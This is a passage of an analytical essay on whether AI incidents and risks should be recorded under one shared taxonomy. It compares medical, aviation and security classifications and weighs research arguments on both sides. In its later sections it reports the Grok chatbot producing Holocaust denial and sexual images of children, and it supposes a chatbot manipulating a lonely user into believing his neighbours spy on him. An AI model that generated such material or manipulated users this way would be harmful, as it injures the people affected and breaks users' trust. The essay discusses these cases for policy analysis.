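| ICD | One death or one episode of care | A diagnosis | WHO's members; governments and insurers that pay by code |
| MedDRA | One patient's report | A suspected reaction | Drug regulators |
| ADREP | One occurrence, though databases count collisions differently | Death, serious injury, major damage, a missing aircraft or a near accident | ICAO and national authorities |
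| CVE | One separately fixable flaw | A weakness that someone could exploit | Mostly customers and their security tools |
| AI incident databases | Varies | Actual harm, alleged harm or hazards, depending on the database | Nobody, for public databases |

Medicine built a shared classification even though doctors disagreed about what counted as a disorder. This weakens a common objection to comparing AI with medicine and aviation, which is that harms in those fields are obvious while harms from AI are disputed. The objection does hold for plane crashes. But ICD-9, from the 1970s, listed homosexuality among the mental disorders, although the American Psychiatric Association had already decided that it was not one. ICD-9 told coders to use the code whether or not they considered homosexuality a disorder. Hospitals in countries that disagreed about this still used the same classification for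 broken legs and pneumonia. WHO's members removed the entry when they endorsed ICD-10 in 1990.

ICD-11 puts conditions from traditional medicine in an optional chapter, because some governments recognise them but many doctors regard them as unscientific. A country can use the rest of the classification without that chapter. An AI taxonomy could also make the welfare of AI systems an optional category, although this would not help to decide whether a company must report harm to them.

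A shared record also doesn't always require agreement that harm occurred. MedDRA can be used to code suspicions, and CVE includes flaws that nobody has exploited. If either system records whether harm occurred, it does so separately.

AI differs more in what counts as one record. It is fairly easy to tell one patient, aircraft or fixable flaw from another. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to a million people, that could count as one incident or a million, and AI incident databases have no common rule for choosing. As CVE's rule shows, a somewhat arbitrary rule could still work if everyone used it.

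Some harms would remain hard to record under any such rule. If a recommendation algorithm makes millions of people sleep slightly worse, it may be impossible to identify any individual case. Medicine has the same problem with air pollution, which almost never appears on death certificates, so epidemiologists estimate its death toll by comparing death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air. Even a perfect AI incident database would need similar studies alongside it.

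AI also lacks a body that can make companies everywhere use the same records. The OECD's reporting framework is voluntary, and the EU can enforce its rules only for systems that fall under EU law. CVE did not need a global authority, but it offered security teams an immediate benefit that AI incident databases do not yet offer. A team that knows a flaw's number can look up which of its computers to fix. A company that reports an AI incident mostly helps others, and may be sued.

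## Arguments for and against a single taxonomy

Several researchers and officials want more uniform categories for AI risk, though few ask for one taxonomy that everyone must use. Slattery and colleagues offer their repository as a "common frame of reference". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) calls for standard taxonomies of incidents and harms, so that people can compare cases across sectors and countries. Agarwal and Nene make a similar case in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, but the taxonomy they propose is for that sector alone, because they think a general one might miss important details. Their combined reasons make up an argument with four premises:

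1. Governing AI requires comparing risks and incidents across borders.
2. Comparison requires common categories.
3. Translating between taxonomies afterwards loses too much information or costs too much.
4. People can agree on common categories without settling their disputes about values.

If all four are true, governments and companies have a strong reason to adopt one taxonomy.

### Whether governing AI requires comparison across borders

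Rare failures are hard to notice in one country's records. Suppose hospitals in ten countries use the same AI system to find strokes in brain scans, and it normally misses one stroke a year in each country. After a faulty update, it misses two. Chance alone would produce two or more misses in a given country in about 26% of years, so no country would have much reason to investigate. Together, the ten countries would have 20 misses instead of the usual 10, and chance alone would produce that many in only about 0.3% of years. But those 20 cases are hard to find if some countries file them under medical errors and others under unreliable software.

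A lot of AI governance doesn't require comparing how often harms occur in different countries. If a city discovers that its benefits system is rejecting qualified applicants, it can fix the system without knowing how often this happens elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether inconsistent taxonomies have harmed anyone. Slattery and colleagues write that a lack of shared understanding "can impede" research and responses to AI risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that regulators "cannot readily compare audit outputs" because there are so many taxonomies, though they work for a firm that sells audits based on its own taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistency makes it harder to learn from incidents. These claims are reasonable, but none comes with an example of a person who was hurt, or a decision that went wrong, because two taxonomies differed.

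The closest thing to evidence is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. They concluded that harms without an agreed definition tend to escape detection, because nobody can score their severity and so they never reach a threshold. But this was a small exercise on paper, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. The finding also mainly concerns missing definitions, whereas two regulators with complete but different definitions might both have detected the same incident.

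Some lack of evidence is expected, because duties to report AI incidents are new and, in the stroke example, nobody would know that the ten countries had missed a pattern. The first premise is therefore plausible for widely used systems that rarely fail, but people have so far asserted the harm from inconsistent taxonomies without demonstrating it.

### Whether comparison requires common categories

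Gomez and colleagues give an example of figures that nobody can compare. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users (about 500,000 people) showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" (roughly, a risk of undermining users' own beliefs, values or actions) in fewer than one in 1,000.

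The two rates measure different problems in different units, although they look similar. Someone who has 20 conversations a week, each with a one in 1,000 chance of such a problem, has about a 2% chance of at least one in a week. Gomez and colleagues argue that companies need to standardise their categories of harm before anyone can combine such data. They compare this with the Basel II banking rules, which made it possible to monitor banks' operational losses once the banks had agreed on categories of loss.

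One objection to a single taxonomy is that researchers can apply common categories later. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared how news media in different countries covered the negative impacts of AI. The researchers classified a random sample of 300 reported impacts by hand, using the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy, and also used a language model to classify impacts. This did not require governments to adopt the taxonomy or journalists to know about it.

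This comparison still used common categories, but only the people making it had to agree on them. It was possible because news articles are public and describe what happened. Outsiders can't reclassify OpenAI's private conversations, and regulators may keep incident reports confidential. The second premise is therefore true when organisations publish only totals, but not when they publish descriptions of individual cases.

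### What translation loses and costs

Crosswalks lose information when agencies publish only totals. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* argues that companies end up with duplicate controls and records when they deal with ISO's standard, NIST's framework and the AI Act separately, but it does not estimate how much this costs them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues are more optimistic about translation. They matched one risk, the leakage of personal data, to seven external frameworks, and argue that a company could use the same evidence for all seven "at the conceptual level". But the match is weakest for the AI Act, where it is only partial. The Act is the only law among the seven, so a mistake there could be the most expensive.

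Machine-readable vocabularies such as those by Golpayegani and colleagues could make translating between taxonomies easier. But adopting the same vocabulary is itself a form of harmonisation, though a much smaller one than sharing a full taxonomy.

The third premise, that translation costs too much, also depends on the cost of switching to a single taxonomy. An agency that switches has to retrain its staff, change its software and reclassify its old records. Reclassifying 10,000 records at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Language models could reduce this cost, but also the cost of translation. None of the works discussed here compares the cost of switching with the cost of translation, so the premise remains unproven.

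### Whether people can agree on categories without agreeing on values

The common reporting framework by Perset and colleagues is meant to work across countries while letting each respond according to its own policies. This seems possible for many incidents. Two governments can record that a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, even if one would fine the manufacturer and the other would blame the pedestrian.

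Standardising is harder when the form asks how bad the harm was. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale and thresholds "encode value judgments", because deaths, psychological distress and loss of dignity all go on one scale. Harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and damaged property, fit thresholds like these better than diffuse harms or those that mostly affect marginalised groups.

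Countries could share only the description of an event and rate its severity themselves. That would work for the pedestrian case, but not for a category such as "unfair treatment", whose name already expresses a judgement. They could instead record how often a hiring system rejected men and women, and let each country apply its own test of fairness. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for observable facts but much less plausible for harms, which most of the proposed taxonomies classify.

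### The argument against one taxonomy

Critics of a universal taxonomy also have four main premises:

1. A taxonomy is good only for a purpose, and purposes differ.
2. Some categories express political values that other people reject.
3. Whoever writes the list decides whose harms people see.
4. Technology outruns fixed categories, and revising them breaks comparisons over time.

They conclude that no single taxonomy should replace the others.

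In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after trying to harmonise existing taxonomies. They wanted to identify AI risks too severe for developers to accept, and at first saw the differences between taxonomies as a problem to fix. They eventually gave up on an "elusive universal taxonomy" and chose eight categories that suited their project, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination.

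Even so, they acknowledge the "immense benefits" that a standard taxonomy could have for comparing risks. Kennedy and Vargas Campos, who want communities to rewrite categories for local use, likewise call general classifications "essential starting points". Both groups therefore object less to a common taxonomy than to relying on it alone.

### Judging a taxonomy by its purpose

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, argue that researchers should look for useful taxonomies instead of the "best" or "correct" one, which nobody can define and which may change over time. Their method starts with a "meta-characteristic", a general property from which all the categories should follow. Researchers choose it based on who will use the taxonomy and for what.

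For example, a taxonomy of computers for people who care about processing power would cover processors and memory. One for people who care about how they can use a computer would cover the user interface and how many programs can run at once.

Nickerson and colleagues propose that a useful taxonomy must be:

- concise, with few enough categories that people can understand and apply it
- robust, with enough categories to distinguish the things that matter
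- comprehensive, so that it covers everything in its scope
- extendible, so that people can add categories when new things appear
- explanatory, so that knowing where something belongs helps people understand it

The first two conditions can conflict. The MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains are easier to learn than the 314 categories of AIR 2024, but they don't distinguish insults based on age from insults based on gender. Nickerson and colleagues admit that a taxonomy could meet all five conditions and still not be useful. The only sufficient condition for usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they recognise is circular.

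They also suggest checking that every category contains at least one item and removing any that are empty. Someone classifying past AI incidents would then have to remove "human extinction", while someone classifying the risks in research papers would keep it because many of them discuss it. Both would have followed the method correctly, so neither taxonomy could simply replace the other.

People's purposes also affect what they consider the risk. Raman and colleagues give the example of hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Its developer may worry about the product's reputation, while a company that adapts the model may worry that it doesn't know what the training data contained. For a user, the danger is relying on false answers, and for a newspaper it may be that readers stop trusting the news.

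But comparing countries is also a purpose. A group of health ministries that wants to detect faulty medical AI could use Nickerson and colleagues' method to produce one taxonomy for that task, and each ministry could use it alongside its own. Critics could reply that "comparison" is too vague to count as a purpose, because the ministries need categories of faults while insurers need categories of losses. The first premise is therefore a good reason not to use one taxonomy for everything, but it allows for one taxonomy per task.

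### Categories that express political values

Governments disagree about political speech and about what counts as bias, so any category for either is likely to offend someone. Raman and colleagues want a standard taxonomy to reflect national, cultural and organisational attitudes to risk. That would be difficult if every country had to use the same categories.

However, the disputed categories may be a minority. Raman and colleagues themselves compared NIST's framework, the AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report*, and found that all three listed similar risks under different names. Kennedy and Vargas Campos note that general taxonomies tend to cover the same seven types of harm, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Countries could share the categories they agree on and make the rest optional.

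This is a good reply to the claim that value disputes make all sharing impossible, but the evidence for it has limits. Raman and colleagues finished most of their work before President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and none of their three documents was Chinese. Countries can also agree on a heading such as "discrimination" but disagree about what belongs under it. Even if they share 17 of 20 categories, their incident totals won't be comparable if most incidents fall under the other three.

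### Who writes the list

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies typically serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the needs of the wider public. Sometimes how a taxonomy is built leaves people out. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from AI systems that generate speech, is based on reported incidents, so it omits unreported harms. It also mentions that such systems can exclude people with speech impediments, but leaves the specific harms to future work.

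Rules about scope can have a larger effect. Gomez and colleagues examined ten incidents, including the reported use of AI by Israel's military to identify targets. They excluded that incident because their criteria follow existing legal exemptions, which often cover military systems. Statistics based on these criteria would therefore omit people killed because such a system wrongly identified them as targets.

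Taxonomies can all have the same gap, so having many of them does not guarantee that they will cover everyone. La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten established classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes and seven covered physical risks, but they were much weaker on risks from how agents carry out tasks and how organisations use them. A single official list would at least give people who felt ignored one place to complain.

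On the other hand, La Malfa and colleagues did not need anyone's permission to publish the missing categories. If every government had to approve a new category, a group with little political influence might wait years. The third premise is therefore a good argument for letting outsiders propose changes, as WHO does for its classification of diseases, and for allowing other taxonomies alongside an official one, but it does not show that having an official taxonomy would be worse than having none.

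### Categories that go out of date

*Not My Voice!* concludes that no taxonomy of harms is ever likely to be complete, because new harms emerge as people discover what systems can do. Galdon Clavell and colleagues gave AI agents their own top-level category partly because the major regulations were written before agents were common.

The fact that taxonomies go out of date is partly an argument for sharing one, because separate taxonomies also go out of date and their makers revise them at different times. Suppose France and Japan share a taxonomy and revise it in 2028. Each country's figures for 2029 won't be comparable with its own figures for 2027, but the two countries' figures will still be comparable with each other. If each country had its own taxonomy and revised it in a different year, comparisons over time and between countries would both be harder.

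Better record-keeping can reduce the damage caused by changing a taxonomy. When Eticas widened its category for leaks of personal data to include other confidential information, it kept the old identifier and redirected it to the new category. It also records which version of the taxonomy each audit used.

These steps make old audits readable, but comparing old totals with new ones still requires someone to classify some cases under both definitions, as statisticians do for causes of death.

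A shared taxonomy is harder to change than a separate one because more people have to agree. Until they do, new harms end up in "other" or in a category that doesn't quite fit.

### When one country's harm is another's protected speech

In February 2026, French police searched the Paris office of Elon Musk's social media platform X. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the investigation covered Holocaust denial by the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, as well as sexualised images of women and children. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over the case in May.

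Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, but the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States. Suppose a chatbot denies the Holocaust to one user in Lyon and another in Chicago. A taxonomy that lists Holocaust denial as a harm would count both answers as incidents, even though the one in Chicago was lawful speech. Without that category, the taxonomy would count neither and would miss an answer in Lyon that may have broken the law.

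Supporters of a single taxonomy could describe an AI system's answer separately from judging whether it is allowed. Answers given in two countries with different speech laws would both go under "denies a documented atrocity", and another field would record whether local law prohibits them. The countries would then have comparable records without having to agree about free speech.

But someone has to look for these answers, and American officials might object to a form that makes companies monitor lawful speech. If the category were optional and the United States left it out, nobody could compare the two countries on Holocaust denial. For this category, the critics are right that a dispute about values can prevent comparison.

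The rest of the French investigation is less controversial. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. France and the United States both prohibit such material, which Vergnolle contrasts with "more contested forms of harmful content". The two countries could count these images the same way and still disagree about Holocaust denial, so the dispute is a reason to leave out one category rather than abandon the whole taxonomy.

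### When a harm fits no category

Research taxonomies already covered the Grok images, although these might also look like a new type of harm because the EU had to amend the AI Act to ban tools that make them. The MIT taxonomy's subdomain for fraud and manipulation mentions "humiliating or sexual imagery", and another subdomain covers child sexual abuse material. The EU ban took effect in December 2026, almost a year after the scandal, but the earlier lack of a specific prohibition may not have been the main problem. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

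Psychological harm from long conversations with chatbots is a better test. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot for hours every day, and it gradually persuades him that his neighbours are spying on him. The MIT taxonomy could put this under overreliance, false information or loss of autonomy, but none of these describes the whole problem. There is also no single moment at which an incident occurred.

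Gomez and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they rated such harms on a five-level severity scale. The harms reached level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any. The scale had no rule for combining categories, so a harm spread over four categories could look less serious than one concentrated in a single category. They escalated the case after grouping many users' experiences, but this seems to have required a judgement that the written scale did not support.

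OpenAI and Anthropic could publish figures without waiting for an international committee because they were free to invent their own measures. A taxonomy fixed in 2022 would probably not have had a suitable category for those figures, which supports the critics of a single taxonomy. But nobody can combine the figures because each company chose its own measures, which supports having one.

Gomez and colleagues think companies should standardise their categories first, then monitor them continuously and set thresholds for reporting unusual increases. The first step may not always be necessary. If the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis doubled in a month, OpenAI could detect this using its own definition, as long as it hadn't changed that definition. But standard categories are needed to tell whether the same thing is happening at other companies, and to stop each company from choosing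 a definition that makes its product look safe.

People could start with provisional categories and standardise them once they understand the harm better. They would need to keep the original descriptions, since a record labelled only "other" can't be reclassified later.

### Reconciling definitions but not taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues take a position between the two arguments. They think governments must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions of an incident, which cause problems because a definition determines what companies have to do. But they think several taxonomies can usefully coexist, because the taxonomies answer different questions.

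This approach avoids the weakest parts of both arguments because it allows for different purposes while recognising that legal conflicts can cause harm. But it depends on telling definitions and taxonomies apart, which is harder than it sounds.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a short taxonomy of harms, and the reporting deadline depends on the category. If an AI system that controls a town's water supply fails, the company has two days to report the failure when an official classes it as a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but 15 days when the official classes it as serious damage to property. Using different categories would therefore create the same conflict as using different definitions.

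A taxonomy that researchers wrote for other reasons can also gain legal force. One of Gomez and colleagues' criteria is whether harm has occurred in a category in the MIT taxonomy. If governments adopted these criteria, that taxonomy's subdomains, which come from a literature review, would help determine which incidents received an international response. Companies would have a reason to argue about the wording of each subdomain, and countries that used a different taxonomy might respond to different incidents.

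Sidhu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this either. They want definitions reconciled, but they list "Should definitions be standardised?" as an open problem. They also defend having several taxonomies, but later write that analysing incidents across a population "requires a common taxonomy and reporting system". Their two positions on taxonomies are compatible if everyone uses one common taxonomy for statistics and others for different purposes, but that is closer to the argument for a single taxonomy than their defence of variety suggests.

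It would be clearer to distinguish categories that trigger a legal duty from categories that only describe an incident. The AI Act's four types of serious harm and its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses trigger duties. The technical causes that contributors record in the AI Incident Database are only descriptive, unless a law refers to them. People can have as many descriptive categories as they find useful, but changing a category that triggers a duty needs the same scrutiny as any other change to the law.

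Even then, reconciling the categories that trigger duties sometimes requires a political decision. A company can comply with two different deadlines by meeting the shorter one, and governments could agree on a common deadline without giving up much. But the EU requires reports of some discrimination that California's law on frontier AI does not cover. To reconcile the two, legislators would have to decide whether the EU should stop requiring these reports or California should start.
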